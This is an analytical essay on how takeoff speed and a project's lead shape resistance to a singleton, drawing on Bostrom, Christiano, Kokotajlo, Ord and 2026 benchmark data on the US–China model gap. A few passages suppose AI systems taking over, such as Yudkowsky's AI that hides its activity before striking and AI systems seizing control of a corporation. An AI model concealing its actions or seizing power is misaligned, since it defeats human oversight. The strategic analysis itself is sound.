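# How takeoff speed and the size of the lead shape resistance to a singleton

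## What would it mean to contest the formation of a singleton?

A singleton, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term, is a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), it can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allotment of territory. A singleton could be a world government, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everybody follows and enforces. Any of these would be able to solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

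Artificial intelligence could lead to a singleton. If one project built superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field, well before anyone else, whoever controlled it might be able to stop others from catching up. Other states, firms and people might object, and a common hypothesis is that how strongly they object depends on how fast AI capability grows and how far ahead the leading project is. On this hypothesis, a project that advances fast and has a large lead takes over quietly, while a slow, close race makes conflict more likely.

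Bostrom warned in 2005 that both creating a singleton and trying to prevent one could be costly and risky. He was especially concerned about one nation trying to create a singleton by force while its opponents still had significant power. Even if a singleton would govern well, the attempt to establish it could start a war. This establishment risk, the chance of catastrophe while someone is setting up the singleton, is separate from the danger of living under a bad one, which Bostrom describes as having all the eggs in one basket.

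### Advantage without a singleton, and the reverse

Bostrom's later book on superintelligence adds a second concept, the decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination" (quoted in *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 notes for a reading group on the book). A project with this advantage could dominate the world, but a singleton exists only once somebody has done so.

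Bostrom gives several reasons why a group of humans might hold such an advantage and not use it. States and people usually get diminishing returns from resources, so a state will not normally risk all its territory for a ten percent chance of a tenfold expansion. Some leaders refuse certain acts on principle, or remember how often revolutions have disappointed the people who made them. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and disenfranchise the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the remaining twenty-five, so each member has some reason to keep the existing rules. Finally, even when the United States had a nuclear monopoly, using it to conquer the world would have meant killing an enormous number of people.

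That last restraint weakens as the advantage grows. Bostrom imagines a country that could disarm all others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, and says a first strike would then be much more tempting. He also expects a superintelligent system to use a decisive advantage more readily than a human group would, partly because a unified agent has no fellow conspirators to fear. So a human project with a moderate advantage could stop short of forming a singleton, but that may no longer hold for a project whose advantage is enormous.

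Grace points out that even an AI program that produced more than the rest of humanity combined might give nobody a decisive advantage, because different parties across society would control its copies. She considers this the usual outcome for new technologies.

A singleton can also form without anyone gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom mentions societies whose values converge, and broad support that grows after a catastrophe, as it did for the League of Nations and the United Nations after the two world wars. Such routes might meet little opposition. The concern here is contested formation, in which rivals oppose an attempt by racing, sabotage, coercion or war. Its opposite is quiet consolidation, in which a project gains a decisive strategic advantage before its rivals recognise the danger or can respond.

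### How fast is fast?

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and takeoff speed refers to how long it takes. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, though he extends the fast class to weeks when he discusses competition between projects. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, use only two classes, with fast meaning days to months and slow meaning years to decades. Bostrom would therefore call both an eight-month and a five-year takeoff moderate, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the first fast and the second slow. Much apparent disagreement about takeoff speed comes from such differences in definition.

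Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, instead measures takeoff speed by the output of the world economy. He calls takeoff slow if the economy completes a doubling within four years before it first completes a doubling within one year. Growth in this scenario would still be much faster than the word "slow" suggests. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year needs about 23 years to double. If successive doublings then took four years, two years, one year and six months, output would rise sixteenfold in seven and a half years without a sudden jump.

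So progress can be continuous and still fast. People who use the label "fast takeoff" tend to conflate how long the transition lasts with whether it is a sudden break from earlier progress. A smooth curve gives a rival warning, since weaker systems will have visibly changed the world before the strongest ones arrive. The length of the transition determines how much the rival can do with that warning. Seven years is enough to build a rival programme or negotiate a treaty, though perhaps not both, and the last doubling in the example takes only six months.

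Estimates of takeoff speed also depend on where the measurement starts. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the global economy to the point when it could do all of them. Its author expects AI research to be automated earlier than the economy at large, so progress would already be speeding up when AI reaches the 20% threshold. If the same two thresholds are applied to AI research alone, the estimated takeoff is slower, with about a 10% chance that it lasts less than a year, 30% that it lasts less than three years and 70% that it lasts less than ten.

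### Two ways to measure a lead

A lead is the gap between the first project and the second, measured either in calendar time or as a ratio of capability. The same lead in time gives a larger ratio when capability grows faster. If the second project is six months behind, the first is about 1.4 times as capable when capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month.

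*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) compares two projects to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the first car is still three seconds ahead at full speed. This applies if each project relies on its own ideas. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally, so the lead grows only slightly in distance and shrinks sharply in time. The lead therefore depends on how much the leader keeps secret as well as how quickly it works.

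Grace says a large gap could open through an abrupt jump in capability, through progress so quick that it amounts to a jump, or through one project growing somewhat faster than the others for a long time. Rivals would have much more trouble spotting a jump in advance than a slow divergence. Bostrom looked at a handful of strategic technology races between the superpowers, such as those for the atomic bomb and the first satellite, and found gaps of a few months to a few years.

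A rival deciding whether to wait or act needs to know both the leader's calendar lead and the ratio of their capabilities. The calendar lead is the time the rival needs to reach the point where the leader stands today. The ratio is a better guide to who would win if the two fought now.

### One winner or several

Bostrom originally compared the length of takeoff with leads of this size. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins, and one power will emerge. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time without any getting overwhelmingly far ahead. A moderate takeoff could go either way. He adds that if takeoff starts slowly and then accelerates, a project that starts only slightly behind may still be far less capable when the first reaches superintelligence, so one power could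 emerge even if two projects take off at the same time.

Christiano disputes the premise that a small group would form a singleton on its own. In a guest passage in Grace's notes, he argues that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a technical edge still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world, and it normally sells or leases what it has, because a technology is worth more the more widely people use it. In war, selling may strengthen an enemy, but he still expects coalitions to form and share technology until at most a handful of factions remain. Anyone who predicts a single winner has to explain why AI is an unusual technology. One explanation would be an abrupt rise in productivity, which Christiano thinks is conceivable but unlikely. *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier instalment of the same reading group, mentions the economist Robin Hanson's criticism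 of the idea that one project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that gradual growth does not rule out a single winner. He is responding to people who cite Christiano to support the reassuring conclusion that growth will be continuous, that some projects will always be only slightly less powerful than the leader, and that coalitions will offset the leader's edge. But Kokotajlo grants that the main historical comparison goes against him. The Industrial Revolution concentrated power in a few nations, but never in only one, and those nations kept one another in check.

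Cotton-Barratt and Ord agree that slow takeoff favours many powers, and give mostly commercial reasons. A company that develops advanced AI will probably license copies for various uses, and a long transition gives competitors time to develop alternatives. Cotton-Barratt and Ord are not sure that a world of many powers is better overall. In the short term, though, it would probably preserve something closer to the existing balance of power, which would leave more time for safety work, and it would depend less on any single system behaving well.

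Their wider case for slow takeoff is that safety would get more attention. Safety researchers would know better what kind of system they were dealing with, and the public might become as concerned about AI as it is about climate change, or more so. Perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work would be done as before. They conclude that people should push towards slow takeoff where they can, but aim today's safety research at fast takeoff, where less work would get done and each extra piece would matter more.

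Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not discuss how the same attention would affect rival governments. If the public understands the stakes, so do generals and intelligence services. Slow takeoff may well make both a single winner less likely and an open struggle more likely.

### Who would resist, and how

Rival states are the obvious opponents. Bostrom expects a powerful state to try to acquire a foreign project by espionage, theft, bribery, threats or conquest. He thinks it might destroy the project if that fails, especially if the host country has no effective deterrent. Rival firms have milder options, such as spending more, hiring away the leader's researchers, or asking regulators to break the leader up.

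The project's own government may be its most dangerous opponent, because the laboratory is within its reach. Bostrom thinks governments would probably nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to takeoff. Christiano, in the comments under Grace's notes, thinks an economically dominant firm is significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions. Nationalisation does not end the contest, however, because it can turn a commercial project into a state programme, and foreign governments will see it as one.

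A project's own staff can also undermine it by leaking information, refusing to work or taking bribes. Bostrom observes that an AI system doing their jobs would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach, so this check weakens as machines take over the work.

The means of contesting a singleton's formation can be roughly ordered from least to most aggressive. The mildest is to race faster, which costs money and may reduce caution but attacks nobody. Next come copying and theft, then legal and economic pressure such as export controls or expropriation, then sabotage of the leader's computers or chip supply, then threats of force, and finally an armed strike and war. Racing and theft are attempts to catch up, whereas most of the more aggressive means aim to slow or stop the leader. A rival can use several of these means at once.

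### Four cases

Combining takeoff speed with the size of the lead gives the four cases in the table below. The table uses Cotton-Barratt and Ord's division of takeoff speeds. The lead is measured in calendar time at the start of takeoff, and its two columns correspond to the ends of Bostrom's historical range. The entries are untested hypotheses.

| | Wide lead (a year or more) | Narrow lead (a few months or less) |
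|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff (days to months)** | Quiet consolidation: rivals learn of the danger too late to act on it. | A short scramble: rivals know the race is close but have little time, and a small lead may become decisive before they respond. |
| **Slow takeoff (years to decades)** | A visible decline: rivals watch the leader pull away and have time to bargain, sabotage or attack. | A long contest: several projects take off together, race and obstruct one another, and nobody wins without an agreement or a fight. |

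The common hypothesis covers only two of these cases, the top left and the bottom right. Speed and lead both change between them, so even if the hypothesis proved correct for both cases, it wouldn't show which factor mattered. The other two cases are harder to predict because speed and lead have opposing effects. A slow takeoff with a wide lead could be more dangerous than a close race, since the followers can see that they are losing and still have time to do something drastic.

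The top row also depends on how long a "fast" takeoff lasts. If it lasts three days, a lead of two months is as good as a lead of two years, because either way the first project finishes before the second begins. The difference between the columns only starts to matter when takeoff lasts about as long as the lead.

### Noticing, being able to act, and choosing to

A rival contests the formation of a singleton only if it notices in time, is able to act, and chooses to act. If it doesn't notice in time, the singleton consolidates power quietly. If it notices but cannot act, it submits. If it could act but chooses not to, it accepts the outcome, either out of fear or because it expects to live tolerably under the singleton.

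Takeoff speed most directly affects whether others notice in time to resist. In Bostrom's account, a fast takeoff could decide the outcome before anyone notices anything unusual, while a slow one leaves plenty of time for news to spread. In a moderate takeoff, a small group of insiders might keep the secret, though he thinks intelligence agencies that already took the possibility seriously would probably have the most promising projects under surveillance. He also mentions an exception in which an outsider who believes a project is close to success intervenes before takeoff starts. This cuts against the hypothesis, because the leader would then face a contest even if the takeoff itself took only a few hours.

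A rival's ability to contest a singleton depends on how much it can do in the window for interference, the time between the first recognisable sign of a decisive lead and the moment when outside action can no longer undo it. A narrow lead helps the rival, since a close follower already has most of what it needs, but this may not be enough. Bostrom thinks a rival who could watch the leader's work in detail might still take many months to switch to the leader's approach. A commenter on Grace's notes replied that a government with access to the code could just run it. Another answered that the code might suit only the leader's own computers, and that the rival might need a while to accept that its own technology was beaten.

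Takeoff speed and the size of the lead explain a rival's choice to act less well than they explain the other conditions for resistance. A rival that expects to be much weaker later has a reason to attack preventively, but it has to weigh that against the damage of a war and the chance that its fears are mistaken. Bostrom allows for "enlightened resistance" where the drawbacks and risks of creating a singleton outweigh the benefits. By the same reasoning, a rival might decline to resist a singleton that offered it a fair share. Two rivals that are equally far behind and have the same time to catch up could choose differently because one expects a vote in the new order and the other expects to be ruled by it.

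## How does a faster takeoff magnify a lead?

A four-month lead puts a project further ahead in a fast takeoff than in a slow one, because more progress happens in those four months. A simple formula gives the size of the effect for two projects that follow the same path of progress.

If capability doubles every d days, a leader who is L days ahead is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower, because L/d is the number of doublings that fit into the lead. For a lead of 120 days, the ratio is about 1.5 when capability doubles every 207 days, 2.5 when it doubles every 89 days, and 16 when it doubles every 30 days. The first two doubling times are in the range that researchers have measured for AI on software tasks, and the third is hypothetical.

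If the doubling time and the leader's head start both stay the same, the ratio of the leader's capability to a rival's stays constant. A leader that is 2.5 times as capable in January is still 2.5 times as capable in December. With a fixed head start, the ratio widens only if the doubling time shortens. If the doubling time fell from 207 days to about 21 and the leader stayed 120 days ahead, the ratio would rise from 1.5 to about 56, because a tenfold speed-up raises it to the tenth power. Ord (2026) makes a similar point about safety in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A tenfold speed-up would give society a decade of ordinary progress every year, with many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, even if the growth curve kept its shape.

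### When progress feeds on itself

Growth could accelerate because AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. A common model of this feedback is dx/dt = k·x^(1+a), where x is capability, k is a constant and a is the strength of the feedback. Growth is exponential when a is zero. When a is positive, doubling capability more than doubles the speed of progress, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The curve then approaches a vertical asymptote, and capability in the model becomes infinite at a finite date.

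Ord illustrates how this could happen with a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems supply all the labour needed to keep making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. In this case, where a equals 1, all the doublings fit into four years.

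The solution of the equation is x = (a·k·r)^(−1/a), where x is the leader's capability and r is the time it has left before the asymptote. The follower is on the same curve but a time L behind, so it has r + L left. The leader's capability is therefore ((r + L)/r)^(1/a) times the follower's. The table shows this ratio for a = 1.

| Lead | Leader has 12 months left | 4 months left | 1 month left |
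|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 5 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 13 |

A one-month lead with one month to go gives the same advantage as a one-year lead with a year to go. For the follower that is four months behind, the leader's advantage takes eight months to grow from a ratio of 1.3 to 2, then only three more to reach 5. The follower could reasonably consider itself a close competitor for most of the takeoff and still end up far behind. This is the arithmetic behind Bostrom's remark about takeoffs that start slowly and then accelerate.

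Weaker feedback can produce larger ratios. If a is 0.5, the ratio is the square of the one in the table, so a four-month lead gives 25 rather than 5 when the leader has one month left. With weaker feedback, the leader takes longer to reach that point from the same start but grows faster once there.

### Explosion or fizzle

Whether a is positive depends on diminishing returns. Ord describes a standard economic model that includes two kinds. First, researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. The model represents this by raising the amount of labour to a power λ, which is at most 1. Second, researchers find the easy ideas first, and the parameter β measures how quickly the remaining ones get harder to find.

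If a fixed number of humans do the research, progress is slower than exponential because ideas keep getting harder to find. If AI systems do it, the amount of labour is computing power multiplied by how efficiently AI uses it, so each gain in efficiency effectively adds researchers. With computing power held constant, the exponent in the growth equation becomes 1 + λ − β, so the a in the ratio formula equals λ − β. Growth explodes if λ is larger than β, which means the added researchers more than make up for the harder ideas.

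The same four-month lead could end up decisive or trivial, depending on λ and β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, then a is 0.3, and a fixed lead becomes more valuable over time. If the values are swapped, a is −0.3. Capability still rises, but its growth rate falls, and the ratio between leader and follower shrinks towards one.

If these parameters are near the border, nobody can measure them well enough to say whether an explosion will occur. Ord stresses that the behaviour of such models is extremely sensitive there, while measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy. He adds that a stretch of accelerating growth doesn't prove an explosion is under way, since returns can change later. In this model, the efficiency of AI labour explodes, rather than its intelligence. Ord treats the result as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

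Ord's main criticism of such models is that they treat the feedback as instantaneous. It takes time to design and train a new model, or to build a faster chip, before the improvement can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the time taken by each trip round this loop the "generation time". If it cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many improvements can happen by any given date, and capability cannot become infinite as long as each improvement is finite, however large. A true asymptote requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. Halving the generation time on each loop is fast enough, but reducing it to a half, then a third, then a quarter of the original is not.

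Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better way to train a large model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but he expects these rewrites to soon stop yielding improvements if the model itself stays the same.

So the figures for the last days before an asymptote shouldn't be taken literally. This matters less for the lead than for the explosion. On any growth curve, the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's level and the follower's equals the lead time multiplied by the average growth rate between their two positions on the curve. For a given lead, the ratio therefore rises whenever that growth rate does, with or without an asymptote. Ord himself expects AI systems that improve their successors to widen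 the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

He sketches a plausible course for such an explosion. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research, then faster than exponentially as AI shortens the generation time. Once research runs at machine speed, growth settles into a much steeper exponential, and finally it levels off. If two projects follow this course four months apart, the ratio of their capabilities starts small, climbs, stays high for a while and then falls back towards one as both approach the same ceiling. A leader that doesn't use its advantage in time may therefore lose it.

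That ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence itself. Ord mentions the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. If leader and follower share these limits, the follower catches up a few months after the leader gets stuck. But he also asks whether all intelligence explosions have to end at the same level. If they don't, the leader could stay ahead permanently.

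Generation times also determine how a lead looks to outsiders. If each generation takes a year, a project four months ahead has a better model than its follower for four months of every year and an equally good one for the other eight. If each generation takes a month, the project is always four generations ahead. Ord suggests that governments might require frontier laboratories to report their generation times.

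### What the ratios leave out

A ratio of capability means little without a stated unit. Ord illustrates this with chess. Elo ratings, which rank players, are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. A player 480 points above another is about sixteen times as strong on that measure. If their ratings are 3,600 and 3,120, the same gap is only 15 percent in Elo, and both figures are correct. A sixteenfold lead in, say, the efficiency of AI research might give a large advantage in a war or very little, and growth equations can't show which.

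The formulas also assume that the two projects differ only in when they started. A follower with more computing power would progress faster and could overtake the leader. Most importantly, the formulas assume that the projects never interact. The follower learns nothing from the leader, and neither project sells anything or spies on the other. Much of the debate about gradual takeoffs is about how such interactions would affect a lead.

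### An Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed

In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo accepts Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argues that there is still at least a 30 percent chance that a single project will be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether or not it chooses to use it.

Kokotajlo says he is no historian, but he is fairly confident that a great power thirty years ahead of everybody else could have taken over the world in the past. He thinks Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of about 1910. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and planes in a dogfight against aircraft thirty years older would be limited only by their ammunition. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years is equivalent to thirty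 years, and he considers leads of that size fairly normal for technology projects.

The evidence for the thirty-year figure is thin. It consists mostly of imagined battles between weapons from different eras, and governing a country takes much more than defeating its fleet. But the rest of the argument can be judged separately, because it concerns how a project could get that far ahead.

Kokotajlo argues that a project can get ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In his toy model, each project makes discoveries at its own rate and decides whether to publish or hoard them. Every project can use its own discoveries plus all the public ones, so the project with the largest private hoard has the most discoveries to use.

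For example, suppose the leader makes 12 discoveries a month and the runner-up makes 10, and both keep them secret, while everyone else together publishes 100. After a year the leader has access to 1,344 discoveries and the runner-up to 1,320. The leader made only about a tenth of the world's discoveries, yet it knows more than anyone else, and its lead over the runner-up grows by two discoveries every month. If projects with more knowledge also discover things faster, the lead grows faster still.

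This works only if the hoard stays secret. Kokotajlo expects leaks and successful spying to increase only a little during a soft takeoff, because the people and institutions involved will be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to make its first bomb. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but entrepreneurs and spies smuggled out blueprints and expertise. However, Kokotajlo thinks a whole economy is much leakier than one AI project.

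He also doesn't think the leader would have to sell its discoveries to survive. He thinks a leading project could live on money from investors, a parent company or a government for about five years. When he wrote, the AI company DeepMind was losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year.

Kokotajlo imagines the leading companies becoming secretive early in the transition, with the first about a year ahead of the second. Leaks, spying and sales might reduce that lead to six months, which he says would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, though his own multiplier gives 5 to 50 years. Six months matches his thirty-year benchmark only if progress is at least sixty times as fast as it was during the Industrial Revolution, so this scenario requires a speedup in the upper part of his range.

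### Ideas or months?

A few months after publishing the essay, Kokotajlo noticed a more serious problem. As he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with one measured in clock time. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of months ahead.

The mistake already appears in the invented numbers above. After a year, the leader is 24 discoveries ahead, and its hoard is growing. But the runner-up gains access to 110 new discoveries every month, so that lead amounts to less than a week of clock time. If everybody then speeds up tenfold, it amounts to less than a day.

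In the exponential formula, a faster takeoff magnifies a lead only if L stays the same while d gets shorter. That happens if each project drives its own acceleration, like the identical cars in Kokotajlo's comparison. If the acceleration comes mainly from public discoveries, L and d shrink together and their ratio barely changes. Kokotajlo concludes that when a leader produces only a small fraction of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

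Even at the same takeoff speed, a lead could grow by very different amounts depending on who benefits from whatever is speeding up progress. An AI system that a laboratory uses only for its own research accelerates that laboratory alone, but if the laboratory releases the system and its competitors use it for their research, they accelerate as well.

Kokotajlo recommended leaving the essay out of a collection of the year's best posts, and wrote in a reply to a reader that its core argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely progress is spread among projects, the more a lead shrinks automatically. But he still thinks that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage during a soft takeoff, and that such leads are reasonably common. He also thinks that research could be unevenly distributed even if takeoff lasts several years. He guesses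 that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the beginning would probably be enough to give a single corporation a decisive advantage.

By a rough calculation, a company that makes and hoards 30 percent of all discoveries during a three-year takeoff at constant speed ends up with about eleven months' worth of the whole field's progress that nobody else has. With a 10 percent share, it has less than four months' worth. Rivals would rediscover some of these ideas on their own, which would reduce both figures.

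Another reader of the review suggested that the social side of spying and leaking might not speed up as much as the technology, which would make hoarding easier than in earlier accelerations. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would be enough to offset the automatic shrinkage. Overall, he judged that a decisive advantage is "probably" more likely this time than in the past. This claim is much weaker than his original one, and it rests more on guesses about secrecy than on the growth model.

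### Close followers

Christiano's case that followers will keep the leader in check has two parts. The first is that a project just behind the leader would have nearly everything the leader has. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that already produces almost as much economic growth and military power. In his view, growth would pass through 30 percent a year on its way from 3 percent to 3,000 percent. He debates this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a very abrupt takeoff, in a long written exchange about Christiano's earlier essay on takeoff speeds (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

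Yudkowsky grants that there will always be some precursor but denies that it has to matter. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, it was almost critical but of little use as a source of power. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95 percent of the brain technology of humans but nowhere near 10 percent of our impact on the world. He says an AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would keep quiet, while one that could hide everything might strike. In each case, a small difference in the technology makes an enormous difference in what somebody can do with it.

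Christiano replies to the chimpanzee example that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers will try to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expects usefulness to improve more smoothly. Yudkowsky thinks this reply misses the example's point, which is that a small change in design can make a mind far more general. He thinks AI research might find such a change too.

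If Yudkowsky is right, the capability ratios above could badly understate the leader's advantage. A follower with two-thirds of the leader's capability might not have crossed a threshold that the leader has, and so have no way to respond. The ratio would be a useful guide only when no threshold separates the two. Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano can point to a case that settles this for AI. Christiano's view fits most technologies better, but he regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, which is a problem for his view when the question is who could dominate the world.

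Christiano's argument has a further problem that doesn't depend on thresholds. Smooth progress guarantees that a project close enough behind the leader is nearly as capable, but four months may not be close enough. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within a year. On that schedule, when a follower four months behind reached full automation, the leader would be at least a third of the way through the time between full automation and significantly superhuman systems.

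### Trade and diffusion

The second part of Christiano's case is that he expects new technologies to spread through sales and leases. In reply to Kokotajlo, he argued that companies let others use their inventions in exchange for money, which funds more inventions. A project that hoards everything gives up this income and falls behind competitors that don't. If its inventions made it far more productive than everyone else, it could have grown to dominate the world economy by selling products, without keeping its inventions secret.

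Rapid growth strengthens this argument. When the economy grows by 3 percent a year, a laboratory can operate on investors' money for five years. If the economy doubles every year, an investor whose fortune stays the same has a sixteenth of their original share of the world's wealth after four years, and can buy a correspondingly smaller share of the available computing power. The patience that Kokotajlo relies on would therefore be hardest to sustain when hoarding was most valuable.

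But a company can sell a model's answers while keeping the model itself and its training methods secret. Its customers, some of whom may be competitors, become more productive but don't learn how to build the model. The leader can then collect the income that Christiano says it needs without giving up the discoveries that keep it ahead. So trade helps a follower stay prosperous more than it helps it keep up technologically.

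Christiano and Kokotajlo also disagree about whether followers could combine against a leader. Kokotajlo considers whether other countries might pool their research and withhold it from the leader, as in a trade embargo. He thinks this would be harder than an embargo on goods, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking to one another rather than on millions of transactions. He adds that a successful coalition would amount to another project, so one project might still come out on top. Christiano expects a coalition to look much like the ordinary world economy, and he thinks it would need no special effort to hold together. He puts more weight on computing power, energy and data. Anyone who owned more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending.

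At that scale, he says, the leader would be a coalition of states rather than a company, and here the two largely agree. According to Kokotajlo's review, Christiano accepts that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this will take less time as progress accelerates. A government can tax the growing economy and spend the proceeds on a secret project, so it doesn't face the commercial pressure that makes hoarding so costly for a company.

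Kokotajlo replies that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He imagines a corporation taking over the United States government through lobbying and activism enhanced by its technology, rather than fighting it. AI systems would probably have taken over the corporation already. If the corporation took over the government, a foreign rival would face a state that didn't need to sell it anything, so the rival would have to keep up through its own research or theft.

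## How close is the race in 2026, and how fast is it moving?

The growth models take the size of the lead and the growth rate as given. By 2026 researchers can estimate both, though mostly for AI models that companies have released or shown to testers. By those estimates, the leading American labs overtake one another every few weeks or months, and China's best models trail America's by somewhat more than half a year.

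### Who is in front?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than fifty benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers can use this single scale to compare models from different years, even when the newer models are too capable for the older tests to measure.

GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, held first place on the index for about a year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and since then the top model has changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest since GPT-4, at just over three months. Sometimes a company's new model replaced its own earlier one. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between laboratories, or roughly one every three months.

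The time a model spends in first place is an upper limit on the public lead. If a rival takes first place after seven weeks, it needed at most seven weeks to match the leader's model. Kokotajlo thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a soft takeoff. Even the low end of that range, nearly four months, is longer than any model since GPT-4 has held first place.

However, the index can only rank models that outsiders have tested, and a laboratory may finish a model long before anyone else sees it. When public leads are this short, differences in release delays can reverse the order. Suppose one laboratory releases its models a month after finishing them, while another waits six months. The second could reach a given level four months before the first and still appear to get there a month later. Epoch AI warns that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable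 models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Those unreleased models would matter most in a bid for a decisive advantage, because a laboratory can use them in its own research.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

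Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run them. The top American models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer's own service. People therefore often use the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones to estimate the gap between the two countries. This measure is imperfect because some Chinese models are closed too, including some of Alibaba's stronger ones.

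Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at four months for January to May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for measurement error, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and the lag would be six months if the open model's main score had to be higher. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The same data could therefore support an estimate of four, six or about eight months.

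The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made a narrower comparison, of hacking ability. It gave models 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. It also measured how far they got through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI gives less weight to the network attacks because it has fewer of them and a model may stall through poor planning rather than weak hacking skills.

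Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, using a statistical method from school examinations. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). Fitting this equation to all the results at once places every model on one scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

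The table compares lags on different tests for DeepSeek V4 and for GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Its other figures come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses a composite score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

| Chinese model | Test | Comparable American model | Lag |
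|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Developer's own results, cited by CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
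| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

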